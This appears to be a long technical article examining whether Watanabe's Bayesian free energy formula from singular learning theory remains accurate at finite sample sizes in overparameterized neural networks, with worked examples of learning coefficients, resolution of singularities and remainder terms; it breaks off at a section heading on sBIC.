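# Whether Watanabe's free energy formula holds at finite sample sizes in overparameterized neural networks

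## The free energy, the learning coefficient and the question of finite samples

Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematical statistics for models in which many different parameter settings produce the same predictions. Neural networks are the best-known example. Sumio Watanabe developed the theory from the late 1990s onward using algebraic geometry. Its central result is a formula for the Bayesian free energy, which measures how improbable the training data were under a model and its prior. For large sample sizes n, the free energy is approximately the total loss on the data at the best parameters plus a complexity term, λ log n. The learning coefficient λ depends on the geometry of the best parameters.

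Classical statistics has d/2 in place of λ, where d is the number of parameters. In a neural network λ can be much smaller than d/2, so researchers have used the formula to explain how networks with so many parameters still predict well on new data. But Watanabe proved the formula for a fixed model in the limit of infinitely many examples. Neural networks often have at least as many parameters as training examples, and the proof does not establish whether the formula describes such networks at realistic sample sizes.

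### Model, prior, posterior and free energy

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions p(x|w), one for each setting w of d adjustable real numbers. For a neural network, w is the list of weights, and p gives the probability of an output for a given input. The training examples X_1, …, X_n are independent draws from a true distribution q, which nobody knows. The prior φ(w) is a probability density over parameters, chosen before any data arrive. The posterior reweights the prior by how well each parameter fits:

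p(w | X_1, …, X_n) = φ(w) · p(X_1|w) ⋯ p(X_n|w) / Z_n

Here Z_n is the integral of the numerator over all w. A Bayesian learner predicts a new example by averaging p(x|w) over the posterior, rather than by choosing a single w. This average is the predictive distribution.

The training loss L_n(w) is the average of −log p(X_i|w) over the n examples, and the population loss L(w) is the expected value of −log p(X|w) under the true distribution q. The population loss gap K(w) = L(w) − L(w0), where w0 is a parameter that minimises L, measures how much worse w predicts than the best parameter does. It is zero if w also minimises L and positive otherwise. If some parameter reproduces q exactly (the "realizable" case), K(w) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to the model at w, a standard measure of how far the model's distribution is from q.

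The free energy is F_n = −log Z_n, where Z_n is the probability of the whole training set averaged over the prior. A low free energy means that the data have high probability under the model and prior together. Statisticians also call the free energy the negative log marginal likelihood and use it to compare models.

It bears on prediction through an exact identity. Let S be the entropy of q, which is the average loss of a forecaster who knows q, and let G_n be the test error above that best possible value: the divergence from q to the predictive distribution. The proof takes two lines:

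p(X_{n+1} | X_1, …, X_n) = Z_{n+1} / Z_n

E[G_n] + S = E[F_{n+1}] − E[F_n]

The first line follows from the definition of the predictive distribution. The second comes from taking the negative logarithm and averaging over all n + 1 examples. *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research* (Watanabe, 2024) gives essentially this argument, and *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (Watanabe, 2022) states the identity for any positive integer n, with S absorbed into the definition of the test loss. The identity does not depend on the shape of K or the size of d. It holds even for three examples and a billion parameters, provided the examples are independent draws from one distribution and the learner uses the ordinary posterior.

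Summing the identity from n = 0, where F_0 = 0, gives

E[F_n] = nS + E[G_0] + E[G_1] + … + E[G_{n−1}]

So the expected free energy, apart from nS, is the sum of the test errors of a learner that receives the examples one at a time. The free energy at a million examples still includes the errors from the first ten, while G_n depends only on the local slope of the expected free energy. At finite sample sizes, an approximation can therefore be good for one of these quantities and poor for the other.

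### Regular and singular models

A model is regular, for a given true distribution, if exactly one parameter w0 minimises the loss L and the Hessian of L (the matrix of second derivatives) is positive-definite at w0. The loss then curves upward from w0 in every direction. With n examples, the posterior concentrates in a ball of radius about n^(−1/2) around w0, and the prior volume of that ball is of order n^(−d/2). Minus the logarithm of this volume is (d/2) log n, the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Schwarz introduced in 1978. Each of the d parameters adds (1/2) log n to the penalty, regardless of its role in the model.

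Singular models lack a unique best parameter, a positive-definite Hessian, or both. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives a simple example from neural networks. If one column of a weight matrix is zero, the corresponding row of the matrix before it can take any value without changing the output. The best parameters then form curves or higher-dimensional surfaces, which may cross, and the loss is constant along them, so counting parameters no longer gives the right penalty.

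What replaces the count is a rate of volume growth. Let v(ε) be the prior probability of the set of parameters with K(w) ≤ ε. Under the theory's assumptions, as ε goes to 0,

v(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

for some constant c > 0. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, which algebraic geometers know as the real log canonical threshold. The integer m, between 1 and d, is its multiplicity. In a regular model the set K(w) ≤ ε is close to an ellipsoid with volume proportional to ε^(d/2), as *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) puts it, so λ = d/2 and m = 1. For a singular model with a prior that is positive on the best parameters, λ is at most d/2 and often far below it.

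Levine uses two simple losses that illustrate the definition. The first is K = w², with w uniform between −1 and 1. The condition w² ≤ ε confines w to an interval of length 2√ε, which has prior probability √ε. Hence λ = 1/2 and m = 1, the regular values for one parameter.

Now take K = a²b² with a and b uniform on the square from −1 to 1. The zero set is the pair of axes, which cross at the origin, and the condition K ≤ ε becomes |ab| ≤ √ε. By symmetry one quadrant is enough. For a below √ε every b qualifies, which contributes √ε. For larger a, b may go up to √ε/a, and integrating over a contributes √ε · log(1/√ε). Altogether

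v(ε) = √ε · (1 + ½ log 1/ε)

so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. A regular model with two parameters would have λ = 1. The second parameter has added nothing to the exponent, and the logarithm enlarges the volume further.

A rough argument connects volume to free energy. A parameter's contribution to Z_n falls off roughly as exp(−nK(w)), so only parameters with K(w) up to about 1/n contribute much. Z_n is then about exp(−nL_n(w0)) times v(1/n), and −log v(1/n) is λ log n − (m−1) log log n plus a constant. A proof takes much more work, mostly because the training loss fluctuates around the population loss.

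### The free energy formula

Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, states the result in the following form. For a fixed true distribution, model and prior that satisfy certain conditions of smoothness and bounded variance, as n goes to infinity,

F_n = nL_n(w0) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + R_n

where the random remainder R_n converges in distribution. In the usual notation R_n is O_p(1), bounded in probability. For a regular model the formula reduces to the BIC penalty.

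Its companion concerns prediction. In the realizable case,

E[G_n] = λ/n + o(1/n)

and when no parameter reproduces q, the constant L(w0) − S appears as an extra term on the right. The appendix of *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) sketches the derivation from the exact identity: the difference between λ log(n+1) and λ log n is about λ/n. Strictly speaking, subtraction is not enough, because a bounded remainder can still change by more than 1/n between one sample size and the next. Nagayasu and Watanabe (2023), in *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases*, are careful here and draw the conclusion about test error only on condition that the error has an asymptotic expansion. Watanabe's 2022 review reaches λ/n by a separate calculation with the posterior.

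The multiplicity m also affects the test error. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Generalization Error in Multinomial Mixtures* (2022) gives the next term after λ/n as −(m−1)/(n log n). Relative to λ/n, this correction shrinks only as 1/log n. For K = a²b², which has just two parameters, it reduces λ/n by 29 per cent at n = 1,000 and still by 14 per cent at a million examples.

The theorem concerns Bayesian learning, but in practice networks are trained with stochastic gradient descent. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) points out that gradient descent does not necessarily find the parameters with the highest posterior probability.

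### Two senses of "overparameterized"

Much confusion about the formula's reach comes from the word "overparameterized". In most of machine learning, it describes a model with more parameters than training examples, d > n. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (Muta and Imaizumi, 2026) uses the word this way. A standard example, which Levine takes from work by Zhang and colleagues, is a two-layer network with only 2n + k parameters that can fit any labelling of n points in k-dimensional space, so it can reach zero training error even when the labels are pure noise.

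In singular learning theory the word usually means that the model is larger than the truth requires: a smaller network could already represent the function that generated the data. Sample size does not enter. Nagayasu and Watanabe study this case. Their data come from a ReLU network (one whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged), and the learner is a ReLU network with at least as many layers and sufficiently wide ones. They prove that

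E[F_n] ≤ nS + λ' log n + C

and, for inputs from a bounded region, λ' is half the number of parameters in the network that generated the data. Suppose that network has ten inputs, five hidden units and one output, hence 61 parameters. Then λ' = 30.5, however many layers the learner adds. The constant C does not depend on n, though the theorem's statement puts no limit on how it grows with the size of the learner.

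Neither property implies the other. A learner with 10,000 parameters and a million examples from the 61-parameter network is larger than the truth requires, but it has far fewer parameters than examples. A network with more parameters than examples may still be too small to represent a complicated target exactly. The many results for models larger than the truth requires are therefore not results about d > n, though readers can easily mistake them for such. They keep the learner's size fixed while n goes to infinity, so the ratio of examples to parameters grows without limit.

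### What a finite sample could change

The theorem describes a fixed model as n goes to infinity, so by itself it gives no sample size at which its approximation becomes good. Statistical physicists often let the number of variables grow without limit instead. In a 2024 review, Watanabe doubts that such a limit exists for layered networks with complicated singularities and leaves the large-scale limit as a problem for future study. Even the analysis of wide networks in *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning* (Watanabe, 2026) assumes that the sample size far exceeds the number of hidden units.

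**The leading term may not dominate.** The remainder R_n converges in distribution as n grows, but it can be large, and *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) objects that a term of this kind provides no explicit control at a finite sample size. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) notes that the prior affects the free energy only through constant-order terms, which can matter a great deal at low n. These terms are constant in n but can grow with d. For a regular, realizable model, Levine gives the limiting remainder as a constant minus half a chi-squared variable with d degrees of freedom. That variable has mean d, so the random part of the remainder averages −d/2, compared with a leading term of (d/2) log n.

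A rough calculation shows how large the remainder can be. Suppose a classifier with 1,000 classes has ten million parameters and a million training examples, and suppose, for the sake of argument, that it is regular. The penalty (d/2) log n is then about 69 nats per example (a nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms), while guessing uniformly among the classes gives a loss of 6.9 nats per example. By Jensen's inequality, the free energy is at most n times the training loss averaged over the prior. For a prior whose typical networks guess almost uniformly, that bound is close to 6.9 nats per example, so the remainder would have to cancel about nine tenths of the penalty. A small λ keeps the penalty small, but it does not by itself make the remainder small.

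**The coefficient may not have reached its limit.** The exponent λ describes v(ε) as ε goes to 0, but with n examples the relevant ε is about 1/n. For K = a²b², the slope of log v(ε) against log ε is 0.39 at ε = 1/1,000 and 0.44 at ε = 1/1,000,000, while the limit is 0.5. This gap is mild, but larger ones arise when the region of parameter space that holds most of the posterior changes with n. Watanabe's 2024 review divides the prior into pieces, each with its own best loss L(w_k) and coefficient λ_k, and shows that the free energy is approximately the smallest of the values nL(w_k) + λ_k log n. A region with a slightly worse loss and a smaller coefficient can therefore hold most of the posterior until n is large. If its loss is worse by 0.01 nats and its coefficient is smaller by 10, its value is the smaller one until n reaches about 9,100. *DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor*,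 an expository post, illustrates such a switch between regions with a one-parameter loss that has two minima, the flatter of which is slightly less accurate. Before the switch, the λ in the theorem belongs to a region where the posterior has little mass. Watanabe does not assume that deep learning is past this stage, and describes even a huge sample as "far smaller than the infinity" for a deep network.

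**The singularity may not be exact.** The low coefficients in singular models come from directions in which the loss is perfectly flat, and the bound for ReLU networks assumes that a smaller network generated the data exactly. There is little reason to expect this of real data. Watanabe's 2022 review mentions earlier work on best parameters that lie near a singularity instead of on it. If the running example's K = a²b² becomes a²b² + τ(a² + b²) with τ > 0, the origin is the only best parameter and the Hessian there is positive-definite. The model is then regular, and λ jumps from 1/2 to 1 no matter how small τ is. But the added term never exceeds 2τ on the square. With τ = 10⁻⁸ and n = 10⁶, it changes minus the logarithm of the prior average of exp(−nK) by at most 0.02, so that quantity still follows the curve with coefficient 1/2.

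## How the formula is derived and where each step needs a large sample

Watanabe's proof replaces the sharp cut-off at K(w) ≈ 1/n in the rough volume argument with the exact integral. Its first move holds at every n. Let K_n(w) = L_n(w) − L_n(w0) be the training loss gap, the sample counterpart of K(w). Then

F_n = nL_n(w0) − log ∫ exp(−nK_n(w)) φ(w) dw

and only the integral remains to estimate. The proof starts with a simpler integral, which has the population gap K in place of K_n,

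Z(n) = ∫ exp(−nK(w)) φ(w) dw

and then accounts for the difference between the two. The informal post *A short ‘derivation’ of Watanabe’s Free Energy Formula* makes this replacement at the outset, on the ground that the dataset is large. A full proof has to justify it, and this is also the step that suffers most when d approaches n.

### The assumptions

Levine condenses the conditions to real-analyticity and a mild bound on a variance. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) names analyticity together with mild integrability and regularity of the parameter set and prior. Written out, mostly as in Watanabe's 2012 paper, they are:

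- The parameter set is compact, it has an interior, and finitely many analytic inequalities define its boundary.
- The prior density is a non-negative analytic function times a positive smooth one.
- The log density ratio f(x, w) = log p(x|w0)/p(x|w) is analytic in w and has at least six finite moments under q.
- All best parameters define the same probability distribution.
- Near the best parameters E[f²] ≤ cK(w) for some constant c. This is the condition of relatively finite variance.
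- The examples are independent draws from q, and q, the model, the prior and d stay fixed as n grows.

Compactness excludes a Gaussian prior over all real weights, unless one cuts off its tails. The shape of the parameter set's boundary can also affect the volume exponent. In *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, Lin (2010) computes this exponent for xy² near a corner of the set and gets 2/3 if the set requires x ≤ y, but 1/2 if it requires y ≤ x. Zeros of the prior can affect λ too. Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice in statistics, is zero at singularities, which makes d/2 a lower bound on λ instead of an upper bound, as Watanabe notes in the 2022 review.

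Analyticity guarantees that the volume v(ε) follows a power law. For example, the function K = exp(−1/w²) on the interval from 0 to 1 is smooth but not analytic at zero, and its volume v(ε) = (log 1/ε)^(−1/2) shrinks more slowly than any power of ε. Networks with ReLU units are only piecewise analytic. In the lecture slides *Singular learning theory*, Pepin Lehalleur (2024) describes the usual practice as pretending that everything is close enough to analytic, and reports that this seems to work well empirically. Watanabe points out that the theory still applies when K is an analytic function times a positive one, so K itself need not be analytic.

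The two conditions on the best parameters hold if the model can reproduce q exactly, or if it is regular. When neither is true, relatively finite variance fails in general, and the free energy then behaves differently. For example, suppose a coin is fair, but the model allows only a heads probability of 0.4 or 0.6. Both values have the same population loss. On n tosses, their log-likelihoods differ by log 1.5 times the excess of heads over tails, which is of order √n. At 10,000 tosses, the standard deviation of this difference is 40 nats, while ½ log n is 4.6. A singular network that is too small to reproduce real data exactly has no general guarantee against such fluctuations.

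### Sorting parameters by loss

The integral Z(n) runs over d dimensions, but its integrand depends on w only through K(w). So one can collect all parameters with the same loss gap t. Let ρ(t) = dv/dt be the density of prior probability at loss level t. Then

Z(n) = ∫ exp(−nt) ρ(t) dt

which is exact for every n and d. All the geometry now sits in a function of one variable, and for large n only its behaviour near t = 0 matters.

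To find that behaviour, the proof uses the zeta function

ζ(s) = ∫ K(w)^s φ(w) dw = ∫ t^s ρ(t) dt

The integral converges when the real part of s is positive, and analytic continuation extends it to the whole complex plane except for isolated poles on the negative real axis. Each pole corresponds to a term of ρ. If ρ contains t^(λ−1) (log 1/t)^(m−1), integrating that term from 0 to 1 gives (m−1)!/(s+λ)^m, which has a pole of order m at −λ. The location and order of the pole nearest zero therefore give λ and m. Poles further out give the corrections, and Lin expresses the coefficients of the full expansion in terms of the Laurent coefficients of ζ at its poles.

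Suppose the next pole lies at −λ₂. Its contribution to Z(n), relative to the leading one, shrinks like n^(−(λ₂−λ)), apart from logarithms. For a fixed model the gap λ₂ − λ is positive, so the correction vanishes eventually. The theorem sets no lower limit on the gap across models, though, and a small gap is ruinous. With K = a²⁰b²² on the unit square,

ζ(s) = 1 / ((20s+1)(22s+1))

and the poles lie at −1/22 and −1/20. The gap is 1/220. At a million examples the second term, which has the opposite sign, is still 85 per cent as large as the first.

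The order of the pole, m, can also grow with d. One example is a linear network one unit wide and ten layers deep, with weights uniform between 0 and 1 and a true function of zero. Up to a constant factor, K is the squared product of the ten weights, so ζ(s) = 1/(2s+1)¹⁰. This gives λ = 1/2, the same as for a single weight, but m = 10. The powers of the logarithm then dominate the power law at any ordinary sample size. 84 per cent of the prior mass has K below one in a million, and at that level the slope of log v(ε) against log ε is 0.06, compared with its limit of 1/2. The example is extreme because this prior favours small products, although the network has only ten parameters.

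### Resolution of singularities

For a general K nobody can integrate K^s directly. The proof relies on a theorem that Hironaka proved in 1964: any analytic function becomes a monomial, locally, after a suitable change of coordinates w = g(u). In each coordinate patch, or chart,

K(g(u)) = u_1^(2k_1) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d)

φ(g(u)) |g′(u)| = b(u) |u_1^(h_1) ⋯ u_d^(h_d)|

where the exponents are non-negative integers, b is positive and |g′(u)| is the factor by which the map changes volume. The zeta function is now a sum over charts. In each of them the variables separate, apart from the harmless factor b, and the first pole from coordinate j lies at −(h_j+1)/(2k_j). So λ is the smallest value of (h_j+1)/(2k_j) over all coordinates and charts, and m is the largest number of coordinates in one chart that attain it.

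The regular function K = a² + b² shows the method at its simplest. Put a = u and b = uv. Then K = u²(1+v²) and the volume factor is |u|, so the exponent is (1+1)/2 = 1, which is d/2 as it should be. A less trivial case in Watanabe's 2012 paper comes from a small neural network with three parameters, for which

K = (ab + c)² + a²b⁴

One of its four charts keeps a and b and replaces c with a coordinate z, defined by c = ab(bz − 1). In this chart, K = a²b⁴(1+z²) and the volume factor is |ab²|. Coordinate a gives (1+1)/2 = 1 and b gives (2+1)/4 = 3/4. No chart gives a value below 3/4, so λ = 3/4, half the value for a regular model with three parameters.

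Compactness makes the number of charts finite, but it can be very large. *An ML approach to resolution of singularities* (2023) describes a resolution as a tree of successive coordinate changes whose size depends heavily on the choices made along the way, and says very little is known about this complexity. *Effective Hironaka resolution and its Complexity* (2012) bounds the number of neighbourhoods at one stage of the algorithm by a multiple of the binomial coefficient "M + d choose d", where M depends on the degree and the dimension. Even with M held at 4, the coefficient grows from 1,001 for ten parameters to about 4.6 million for a hundred.

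It is less clear that a large number of charts does any harm, because the charts are a device of the proof, and λ, m and the integral Z(n) are the same for every resolution. A regular model resolved as above needs d charts, yet its integral is an ordinary Gaussian one. However, when there are many charts, adding up the errors chart by chart does not give a useful error bound.

### The Laplace integral, and K = a²b² worked out

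Once ρ is known near zero, the substitution t = u/n (u is now a single variable) turns its leading term into

n^(−λ) ∫ exp(−u) u^(λ−1) (log n − log u)^(m−1) du ≈ Γ(λ) n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1)

where Γ is the gamma function. Minus the logarithm of the right-hand side is the penalty in the free energy formula, up to a constant. The approximation consists in dropping log u next to log n. If m = 1 there is nothing to drop. If m is larger, the relative error shrinks only like 1/log n.

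The previous section's example, K = a²b², has m = 2. *Singular Learning Theory*, a set of slides by Lin (2011), obtains nearly the same function from a coin-tossing model. Someone tosses a fair coin with probability 1 − y and otherwise tosses a second coin that lands heads with probability (1+x)/2, so the overall probability of heads is (1+xy)/2. If the true probability of heads is 1/2, the best parameters are those with xy = 0, which means the second coin is either never tossed (y = 0) or also fair (x = 0). The loss gap is −½ log(1 − x²y²), which is close to x²y²/2 near its minimum.

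For K = a²b² itself, with a uniform prior on the unit square, every step can be done by hand. Differentiating the volume v(ε) = √ε (1 + ½ log 1/ε) gives the density, and the other two lines follow:

ρ(t) = ¼ t^(−1/2) log(1/t)

ζ(s) = 1/(2s+1)²

Z(n) ≈ (√π/4) n^(−1/2) (log n + 1.9635)

The number 1.9635 is γ + 2 log 2, where γ is Euler's constant. Since ζ has no other pole, no further powers of n appear, and the error in the last line is exponentially small. At n = 10, the error is about one part in ten million.

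The effective learning coefficient is minus the slope of log Z(n) against log n:

λ(n) = 1/2 − 1/(log n + 1.9635)

| n | −log Z(n) | λ log n | λ log n − log log n | λ(n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 2.09 | 3.45 | 1.52 | 0.387 |
| 10⁶ | 4.96 | 6.91 | 4.28 | 0.437 |
| 10¹² | 11.24 | 13.82 | 10.50 | 0.466 |

The leading term alone is too large by 66 per cent at a thousand examples and by 39 per cent at a million. With the log log n term included, the formula is too small by 27 per cent and 14 per cent at the same sample sizes. λ(n) comes within one per cent of its limit only at about 10⁸⁶ examples. Convergence is this slow even with two parameters, an exactly singular loss and no sampling noise, so slow convergence alone is weak evidence that a model has too many parameters for its data.

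### From the population loss to the training loss

The real free energy contains K_n, which depends on the sample. Relatively finite variance keeps the difference between K_n(w) and K(w) to the order of √(K(w)/n) near the best parameters, which suggests writing

K_n(w) = K(w) − √(K(w)/n) · ξ_n(w)

The trouble is that ξ_n has the form 0/0 wherever K = 0, and its limit there can depend on the direction of approach. Resolution cures this as well. In a chart, K is the square of the monomial M(u) = u_1^(k_1) ⋯ u_d^(k_d), and the variance condition makes the log density ratio divisible by M, so f(x, g(u)) = M(u) a(x, u) with a analytic in u. One factor of M cancels, which leaves

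ξ_n(u) = n^(−1/2) Σ (M(u) − a(X_i, u))

This is a sum of n independent terms with mean zero, and it makes sense on the best parameters too. As n grows, a central limit theorem for random functions makes ξ_n converge to a Gaussian process ξ, a random function whose values are jointly Gaussian. Setting t = nM(u)² gives, where M is positive,

nK_n = t − √t · ξ_n(u)

The right-hand side depends on the sample size only through ξ_n, so the noise changes the constant term in the free energy but not λ or m.

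That constant can still depend strongly on d. The expression t − √t ξ is never below −ξ²/4. In the realizable case, ξ has variance 2 at each best point, whatever the number of parameters, so ξ²/4 averages 1/2 there. But a regular model with d parameters has a sphere of directions around its best parameter, and the largest value of ξ²/4 over that sphere averages d/2. Watanabe gives d/2 as the limiting average of nL_n(w0) − nL_n(ŵ), where ŵ is the parameter with the lowest training loss, and adds that the difference is much larger in singular models. So one cannot simply substitute a fitted network's training loss for L_n(w0) in the formula.

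There is also a more basic difficulty, because the argument so far concerns only a neighbourhood of the best parameters. The proof must show that the rest of the parameter set contributes next to nothing. Let η_n(w) = √n (K(w) − K_n(w)), and let ‖η_n‖ be its largest absolute value over all parameters. Wherever K(w) ≥ n^(−r), with r between 0 and 1/2,

nK_n(w) ≥ n^(1−r) − √n ‖η_n‖

For a fixed model, ‖η_n‖ converges in distribution as n grows. The first term on the right then dominates, and parameters far from the best ones receive exponentially little weight.

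In the simplest case, η_n is linear in d weights confined to a unit ball and has independent Gaussian coefficients of unit variance. Then ‖η_n‖ is the length of a Gaussian vector, which is about √d. With r = 1/4, the first term outweighs the second only if n exceeds d². A smaller r relaxes this towards n > d, but the local analysis then has to hold in a larger neighbourhood. At d = n the right-hand side is n^(1−r) − n, which is negative for every permitted r, so the inequality excludes nothing.

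The formula may still hold when the inequality fails, but K_n and K do differ substantially for networks that can fit noise. In regression with unit-variance Gaussian noise, a network that passes through every training point has a lower training loss than the true function, by half the average squared noise. K_n is therefore about −1/2 at that parameter, while K is never negative, so the two differ by at least about half a nat per example. This gap does not shrink as n grows if the network also grows and can still fit every point. How much such parameters change the free energy depends on their prior probability, which the local geometry around w0 does not determine.

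*PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* also locates the problem in the step from K_n to K, which requires a law of large numbers that holds for all parameters at once. This in turn requires a bound on the number of small balls needed to cover the parameter set, and the logarithm of that number typically grows in proportion to d. The paper concludes that these arguments do not apply directly when d is substantially larger than n, and it uses inequalities for posterior averages instead. Pepin Lehalleur is more hopeful about the original proofs, and remarks that they produce bounds for every n, though as far as he knew nobody had applied them.

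*An Asymptotic Approximation of the Marginal Likelihood for General Markov Models* (Zwiernik, 2010) studies tree-shaped models of binary data with hidden variables. It avoids the whole step by assuming that, from some sample size on, the observed proportions stop changing and lie exactly inside the model. The log-likelihood is then n times a fixed function, so the Laplace integral is enough. Real proportions keep fluctuating, so results of this kind describe the geometry and leave out the sampling noise.

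### Independent copies, relative error and posterior odds

The calculation for a²b² extends to many parameters. Take k separate pairs, each with its own uniform prior, and let K be the sum of the a_i²b_i². This K is the loss gap for a model that represents each of k quantities as a product a_i b_i, when the true values are all zero and each quantity is measured n times with noise variance 1/2. The integral factorises, so −log Z(n) is k times its value for one pair. By Lin's rule for sums of functions with separate variables, the coefficients λ add up to k/2 and the multiplicity is k + 1.

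With k = 1,000 and n = 1,000, there are 2,000 parameters, twice as many as examples. The penalty −log Z(n) is 2,085 nats. The leading term λ log n is 3,454 nats, which is 66 per cent too large, and including the log log n term brings the formula to 1,521 nats. The relative errors are the same as for one pair, but the remainder has grown from 0.56 nats to 564. If k grows in proportion to n, the remainder grows without limit, whereas in the theorem it is bounded. The ratio of the penalty to λ log n still tends to 1, but slowly, with the difference shrinking as log log n over log n.

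The product model is a favourable case because each example includes a measurement of all k quantities. A thousand examples therefore contain a million numbers, a thousand for each pair. In a real network, different parameters affect the same outputs, so they don't have separate measurements. The calculation also uses K and leaves out the fluctuations of K_n.

A constant relative error is acceptable for estimating roughly how large the penalty is. In the example, (d/2) log n would be 6,908 nats, so λ log n is much closer to the truth, though still not very close. Absolute errors matter when comparing two models, because if the models are equally probable beforehand, the posterior odds between them are the exponential of the difference in their free energies.

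*Algebraic Methods for Evaluating Integrals in Bayesian Statistics* (Lin, 2011) gives a small regular example of 100 coin tosses with 53 heads. The fair-coin model has a free energy of 69.3 nats, and a model with an unknown heads probability and a uniform prior has 71.2. The free energies differ by less than three per cent, but the odds are 6.7 to 1 in favour of the fair coin. Using BIC for the second model changes the odds to about 8.4 to 1, which would hardly alter the conclusion.

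In the product model, the errors add up across pairs. A simpler model replaces each product a_i b_i with a single parameter c_i, uniform between 0 and 1. Both models can make exactly the same predictions and both have λ = k/2, but the product prior puts more probability near zero, where the true value lies. With the population loss, the integral for one pair is (log n + 1.9635)/2 times the simpler model's, or 4.4 times at a thousand examples. For ten pairs, the odds are about 3 million to 1 in favour of the product model. The leading term alone gives even odds, and adding the log log n term gives 250 million to 1, which is too high by a factor of 84.

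The formula has a similar error on real data. Lin's slides analyse a table of 132 schizophrenic patients, classified by recovery time and by how often relatives visited. The model assumes two hidden groups of patients and has nine parameters, but λ is 7/2 instead of 9/2. The integral can be evaluated exactly, and the free energy is 273.19 nats. The formula gives 275.91 when the fitted distribution replaces the unknown true one, an error of one per cent in the free energy and 19 per cent in the penalty. In a comparison with another model whose free energy is known exactly, this error would shift the odds by a factor of 15.

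## The lower-order terms and bounds that hold at every sample size

The formula missed the free energy by 2.7 nats in Lin's table of 132 patients and by 564 nats in the product model with 1,000 pairs. Both errors are part of the remainder R_n, and the theorem establishes only that R_n stays bounded in probability as n grows. Part of R_n is a constant determined by the prior and the shape of the loss, and the rest varies with the sample.

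### The remainder of a regular model

For a regular model one can write the remainder down. Near the parameter ŵ with the lowest training loss, that loss is close to a quadratic function. Z_n is then close to the prior density times a Gaussian integral, which equals (2π/n)^(d/2) divided by the square root of det I(w0). The matrix I(w0) is the Fisher information, in the realizable case the same as the Hessian of L at w0. Taking minus the logarithm gives

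F_n ≈ nL_n(w0) + (d/2) log n + ½ log det I(w0) − log φ(w0) − (d/2) log 2π − ½χ²_d

The last term, half a chi-squared variable with d degrees of freedom, appears because the formula uses L_n(w0) where the Gaussian integral has L_n(ŵ).

The three terms before it depend on d but not on n. The determinant is a product of d eigenvalues, and if the weights are independent under the prior, φ(w0) is a product of d densities, so their logarithms are sums of d numbers. With a uniform prior and uncorrelated parameters, the whole penalty is the sum over parameters of log(prior width / posterior width). The part of each summand that grows with n is ½ log n.

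The constant can even cancel the leading term. Take a linear model y = w·x plus noise of variance 1, with d independent inputs. Each input has mean zero and variance 1/d, which keeps the outputs of order one however large d is. Let the prior on each weight be standard normal and the true weights zero. Then K(w) = |w|²/(2d), the three constant terms add up to −(d/2) log d, and the integral has an exact value:

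−log ∫ exp(−nK(w)) φ(w) dw = (d/2) log(1 + n/d)

With a million parameters and a million examples, (d/2) log n is 6.9 million nats, while the exact value is 0.35 million. The constant is −6.9 million, so including it makes the formula give zero. In this model, the formula's accuracy with the constant included depends on n/d. At a hundred examples per parameter, the result is within about 0.2 per cent of the exact value.

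The random part, which averages −d/2, is also of order d. Its standard deviation is √(d/2), or 707 nats for a million parameters, so nearly all of it is a predictable shift. Replacing L_n(w0) with L_n(ŵ) removes the random part, and Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*, note that the error of the full Gaussian approximation is then of order n^(−1/2). That rate holds for fixed d. When a linear model with one output has more parameters than examples, the Hessian of its training loss has rank at most n, so its determinant is zero, ŵ is not unique, and the approximation around ŵ cannot be used.

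### The remainder of a singular model

There is no such general recipe for singular models. Drton and Plummer wrote that the remainder is very difficult to estimate and that they knew of no successful higher-order approximation in singular models of statistical interest. The remainder becomes tractable if the loss is already a monomial, the form that resolution of singularities produces in each chart. Bhattacharya, Pati and Plummer treat this case with elementary probability in *Evidence bounds in singular models* (2020).

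They draw w from the prior and look at the random number T = K(w). On the unit cube, with K a product of powers and the prior density one too, −log T is a sum of independent exponential variables. Coordinate j contributes a variable with mean 1/λ_j, where λ_j = (h_j+1)/(2k_j) is the candidate exponent from the previous section. The integral Z(n) is the average of exp(−nT). If all m coordinates have the same λ_j = λ, then −log T has a gamma distribution, and for large n

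Z(n) ≈ Γ(λ) λ^m / (m−1)! · n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1)

So −log Z(n) contains the constant log (m−1)! − m log λ − log Γ(λ), which grows faster than m.

The linear network with ten layers of width one has λ = 1/2 and m = 10. At a million examples, the log log n term and the constant are both larger than the leading term, λ log n, which is 6.9 nats. Subtracting 9 log log n gives −16.7, which is impossible because Z(n) is an average of numbers between 0 and 1, so its negative logarithm cannot be negative. Adding the constant, 19.2, brings the total to 2.4, but the exact value is 0.22.

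The gamma distribution also indicates when the λ log n regime begins. The mean of −log T is the sum of the 1/λ_j, which is 20 in this network. Until log n passes 20, at about 500 million examples, a typical draw from the prior has a loss gap below 1/n, so the data exclude little of the prior.

Bhattacharya and colleagues also state their result as a two-sided bound. For any monomial there are positive constants C₁ and C₂, free of n, with

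C₁ n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1) < Z(n) < C₂ n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1)

On its own, this statement adds little to the asymptotic theorem, because such constants exist for all n ≥ 2 whenever the ratio of two positive continuous functions tends to a positive limit. The constants depend on d and on the exponents k and h, and they may be enormous. The proof is more useful than the statement because the exact distribution of K(w) under the prior gives Z(n) at any sample size.

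For the actual integral, which has K_n in place of K, the same paper derives an exact expression when all the λ_j that occur are equal. The noise enters through a random function W_n, which equals the previous section's ξ_n up to sign. If S is the largest absolute value of W_n, noise can raise log Z by at most about S²/4. The paper assumes that S stays bounded in probability as n grows, and justifies this for a network with a single tanh unit and two weights. The assumption is mild for a fixed model, though S²/4 averages about d/2 in the regular case.

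### What sBIC does with the remainder

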